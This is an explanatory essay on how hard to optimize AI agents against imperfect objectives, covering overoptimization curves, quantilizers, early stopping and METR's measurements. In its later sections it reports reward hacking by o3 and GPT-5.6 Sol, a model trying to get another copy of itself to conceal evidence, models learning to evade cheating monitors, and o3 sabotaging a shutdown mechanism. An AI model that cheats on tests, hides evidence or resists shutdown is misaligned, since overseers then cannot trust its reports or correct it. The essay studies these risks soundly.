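Retraining an AI system would become more like renegotiating a contract if deployed systems commonly resisted correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might have to "buy out" a powerful system, giving it an incentive to accept a new reward function. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down.

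The multitask argument carries over better than the rest of contract theory because it doesn't depend on refusal, risk or rents. But it does depend on the agent doing some good work without being rewarded for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system has no tendency to do that, so optimizing less strongly only delays the loss. People do such work partly for reasons outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid for each box moved across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because a court, an employer or the worker's own conscience would penalize breaking it. A robot with the same reward has no such reason to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

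No court enforces unwritten terms against a robot, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding norms require. They doubt that designers could simply write the norms in. Language models have made part of this easier, since they learn a great deal about human norms from their training text. But a model that knows people don't want broken vases may still break one if its training rewards only moving boxes. It would take experiments to find out how much of its good behavior survives training on a narrow score.

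## How hard to optimize an AI agent against a fixed objective

Since 2022, researchers have been measuring how a language model's true quality changes as optimization raises its score on a proxy. Their results are relevant to a choice every developer faces. Developers can optimize as hard as possible, at least where a machine can fully check success. They can limit how hard they optimize and stay ready to correct the objective. Or they can put more work into the objective itself and revise it as failures appear.

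### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the original experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring quality precisely takes a great many human judgments, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimized language models against the smaller reward models, which served as the proxy objective, and scored the results with the large one, which served as the measure of true quality.

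One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues expressed the pressure as a distance d from the starting model, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ (the KL divergence). For best-of-n sampling,

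d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They found that true quality, counted as the gain over the starting model, follows

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. The formula, chosen using samples of up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5. Raising β to 0.2 moves the peak to d = 2.5, and the gain is gone by d = 5.

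| Answers per prompt | Distance d | True quality, β = 0.1 | True quality, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 | 0 |

Nobody would draw 200 billion answers to one prompt, so best-of-n sampling rarely does much damage at these values. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further, and Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula for it, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. The distances are not comparable between the two methods, but in both, the proxy score keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, as in the recommendation example.

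A larger β resembles a less complete specification, though Gao and colleagues don't make this comparison. It is an inference from their finding that β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, presumably because a bigger model captures more of what the judge rewards. If the comparison holds, optimization should stop earlier when the objective is less complete.

People sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. The experiment can't measure the effect of this because it treats the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

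### What later work found

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

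Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance squared, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The gain rises in step with the distance until K reaches about ln M. Past that point, the data can't support further optimization, which either brings no gain or does harm.

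They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. The square root was clearly better than the logarithm only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

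The rule implies steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. If the peak gain were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Doubling the gain would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. These figures probably overstate the difficulty of improving an objective, because Aouad and colleagues assume the designers choose all their comparisons in advance. They leave open how much better designers could do by collecting data where the proxy has gone wrong.

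### Optimizing hard where a machine can check success

Strong optimization can still improve quality when the measure is imperfect. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point on the proxy then brings half a point of quality on average, however high the score goes. Picking the best of 10 answers gains 1.09 standard deviations of quality, and picking the best of 1,000 gains 2.29. With a perfect measure the gains would be 1.54 and 3.24, so the noise reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues used this result to show that noise of this kind can't explain the fall in quality they measured. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

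Formal proofs avoid this problem. A mathematician states a theorem in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof against fixed rules. The check is therefore as reliable for an unusual proof as for a routine one. If the theorem is all that matters, the objective is complete, which favors a fixed-price contract. Optimizing the agent less hard would then produce fewer theorems without reducing the risk of a false one.

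The weak point in theorem proving is the statement of the theorem. If a mathematician accidentally writes assumptions that contradict each other, any conclusion has a valid proof, and a strong proof search is more likely to find it than a weak one. A similar mistake is easy to make in software. A checker that tests only whether a sorting program's output is in order will give full marks to a program that returns an empty list. Also checking that the output contains the same items as the input completes the objective for sorting, but nobody could write down every such condition for a payroll system.

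A proof checker also evaluates only the finished proof, so it will not detect any harm an agent causes while searching for proofs on a computer connected to other systems. The case for hard optimization therefore holds only when the agent's answer can be checked and its workspace is isolated from other systems.

### Limiting the pressure

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the best theoretical argument for limits. It studies objectives that score only outcomes, which are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. An agent that acts at random achieves nothing but also does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. An agent that understands the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal may do great harm. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between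 the performance of these two agents and call anything below it catastrophic.

They then prove a minimum amount of information about people's wishes that an objective must contain to keep a perfectly capable agent above the threshold. The minimum grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. It also grows as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because the objective then has to cover more alternatives. In their example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could improve its score by loosening the safety limits that trigger them. They estimate that describing a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

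That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate. Suppose pursuing an arbitrary goal scores 0.01 in the formula, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the most attainable outcome is attainable one time in a billion. The formula then requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is far from prohibitive. The theorem proves that the requirement exists, but its size depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, and nobody has measured that for a real task.

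Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do better than a random one even when its objective contains very little information, as long as the optimization pressure is right. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a suitable objective and level of pressure exist but gives no way to find them.

**Early stopping**, the simplest limit in practice, means ending the optimization before the proxy score stops rising. On the best-of-n curve, stopping at half the ideal distance gives three quarters of the possible gain. A half share gave the same fraction in the effort rule because the two formulas have the same shape. Going too far is worse than stopping short by the same factor. Twice the ideal distance removes the entire gain, and going further leaves the model worse than when it started.

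If a developer knows only that β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, the best compromise is to stop at d = 3.3, which gives up about 11% of the possible gain whichever value is correct.

Another common method is to subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, true quality depended only on the model's final distance from that point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving quality, so the score became a less reliable guide to it. They cautioned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

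**Quantilizers** limit the choice of action directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI summarized in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top 10%.

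Sampling only from the top 10% of actions makes each of them ten times as likely as before and rules out every other action. If harm is never negative, the expected hidden harm can therefore be at most ten times that of ordinary behavior. Sampling from the top 1% raises the limit to 100 times.

Suppose the scores of actions follow a normal distribution and value is measured in standard deviations. If one in 100,000 ordinary actions does harm worth 1,000, the expected harm per ordinary action is 0.01. In the worst case, the harmful action has the highest score.

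| How the agent chooses | Average score | Chance of the harmful action | Score minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | −0.01 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.65 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.67 |
| Random pick from the top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 100 | −6.6 |
| Best of a million draws | 4.9 | Almost certain | −995 |

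Caution lowers the score, as the second column shows. Sampling from the top 10% gives up almost two thirds of the score that the best of a million draws would get. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 0.91 to the score but also adds up to 90 times the ordinary expected harm. In the worst case, the gain outweighs the added harm only if the ordinary expected harm is below about 0.01.

The bound covers a single decision. If an agent makes three decisions in a row and samples from the top 10% each time, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as under the starting distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that the method depends strongly on the starting distribution. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of decisions, so its designers would have to apply the rule to whole plans instead of single steps, and use a starting distribution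 in which harmful plans are rare.

### Improving the objective

Limits on optimization can only help a developer get close to the peak of the curve, while a better objective raises the peak. The peak's height is α²/(4β), so halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the best possible gain from 1.25 to 2.5. It also doubles how far the developer can safely optimize. Planning has a similar benefit in the Bajari-Tadelis model, where a more complete design makes strong incentives less costly.

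In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more data both improved the objective. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved true quality, while making four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

Revising the objective partway through may help too. Suppose the developer divides the same total distance into k rounds of reinforcement learning and trains a new reward model on fresh judgments before each one. The formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of β × d × ln k. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would produce 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4, times the gain of one round. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same from one round to the next, and the calculation applies the formula at short distances, where they think it probably fails.

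The theoretical objections to a fixed objective are also much weaker if the objective can change. The catastrophe theorem covers only objectives that designers set before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could give feedback while the agent works and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave the question of when this would be enough to later research.

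Revising an objective fixes only the failures that somebody notices. After a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, the developer can repair the flaw or punish the model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, recommends repairing the flaw. Punishment reduces the reward for cheating that a monitor detects, but it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. METR cites evidence that under strong optimization, models learned to get around the monitor instead of giving up the behavior.

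### Reward hacking in recent models

The pattern in Gao and colleagues' experiments arose because models drifted into answers the proxy overrated. By 2025, models were exploiting weaknesses in their tests more directly. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software and research tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one of them. These figures are for an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version and thinks it probably missed some cases.

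The large gap between the two sets may have several causes. In the research tasks, the model could read all of the scoring code, which made flaws easier to find. Those tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

The behavior was not a simple misunderstanding. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fit what the user wanted, it answered no every time. On one task, telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most attempts. People paid to get the best possible score on the same tasks almost never cheated in this way, much as the worker walks around the vase without being told to.

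Even rare cheating matters when developers optimize hard. Suppose 0.7% of a model's runs cheat, and every cheating run outscores every honest one. If a developer keeps the best of 10 runs, the chance that it cheated is about 7%. For the best of 100 runs the chance is about 50%, and for the best of 1,000 it is about 99.9%. Reinforcement learning would have a similar effect, since it makes high-scoring behavior more common.

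Learning to cheat during training can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on the company's coding exercises also began to fake good behavior and tried to sabotage work on AI safety. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but the problems persisted when it carried out tasks with software tools. The researchers had deliberately told the model about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how often it does.

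A year after its report on o3, METR could no longer get a reliable measurement of a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores the cheating runs.

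| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts them as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheated, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

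METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says it may become more worried if later models appear to behave much better, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that an objective has improved.

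### Matching the pressure to the task

The evidence favors hard optimization only for tasks where a program can check everything that matters and the agent can't interfere with the program. Formal proofs and some narrow computing problems, such as sorting, come closest to meeting these conditions. METR's comparison of its two sets of tasks gives a reason to hide the scoring code from the agent, though the sets differ in other ways that make it hard to say how much this would help. The argument for optimizing hard on checkable tasks rests mostly on how the checkers work, because the measured curves all come from learned reward models, which are much easier to fool.

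For most software work, improving the objective looks like the best use of effort. Tests cover part of what users want, mistakes are usually reversible, and developers can add a test when they find a gap. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as fairly harmless because the code usually failed in obvious ways. Moderate optimization pressure is still sensible while the tests are being improved. Developers can keep a second set of checks out of training and stop when the training score rises but the score on the second set no longer does. These checks serve the same purpose as the large reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They lose their value if developers repeatedly use them to choose between models, because they then become part of the objective.

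Limits on optimization matter most where harm is hidden or can't be undone, as in running a power grid or managing a large sum of money, because revising the objective after a failure comes too late. Similarly, a buyer does better to give up strong incentives once a procurement is complex enough. The analogy is loose, since developers can retrain a model without its consent and a model has no reason of its own to do careful work. The limit has to keep the system near behavior that people already know to be acceptable, and someone has to keep checking that it stays there.

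### Useful work left undone

One objection to weak optimization is that the system leaves useful work undone. If a medical research agent is too cautious to find a treatment, patients die who could have been saved.

On ordinary tasks, stopping optimization early loses less than it first appears. Zero on the overoptimization curve means as good as the starting model, which can already do a lot, so a developer who stops early gives up only some of the improvement over that model. Most of that improvement comes early. With β = 0.2, drawing 100 answers per prompt instead of 1,400 gives up only about 6% of the possible gain. Beyond the curve's peak, further optimization raises the score but makes the work worse.

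The objection is much stronger when the value comes from a rare success. If one ordinary attempt in a million would solve an open problem, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of attempts finds the solution at most once in 100,000 attempts. Early stopping has a similar drawback, because an unprecedented solution is far from what the starting model usually produces.

For such tasks, developers can often separate the search from the action. An agent might search as hard as it can for a molecule that binds to a given protein, working in a closed simulation, while people test its best candidates in a laboratory before anyone takes them. The simulation is an imperfect proxy, so many candidates will fail. A failed laboratory test takes some money and time, while an agent allowed to treat patients directly could harm them before anyone noticed the error. This is slower than letting the agent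 act alone, and it works only if the tests can detect the harms that matter.
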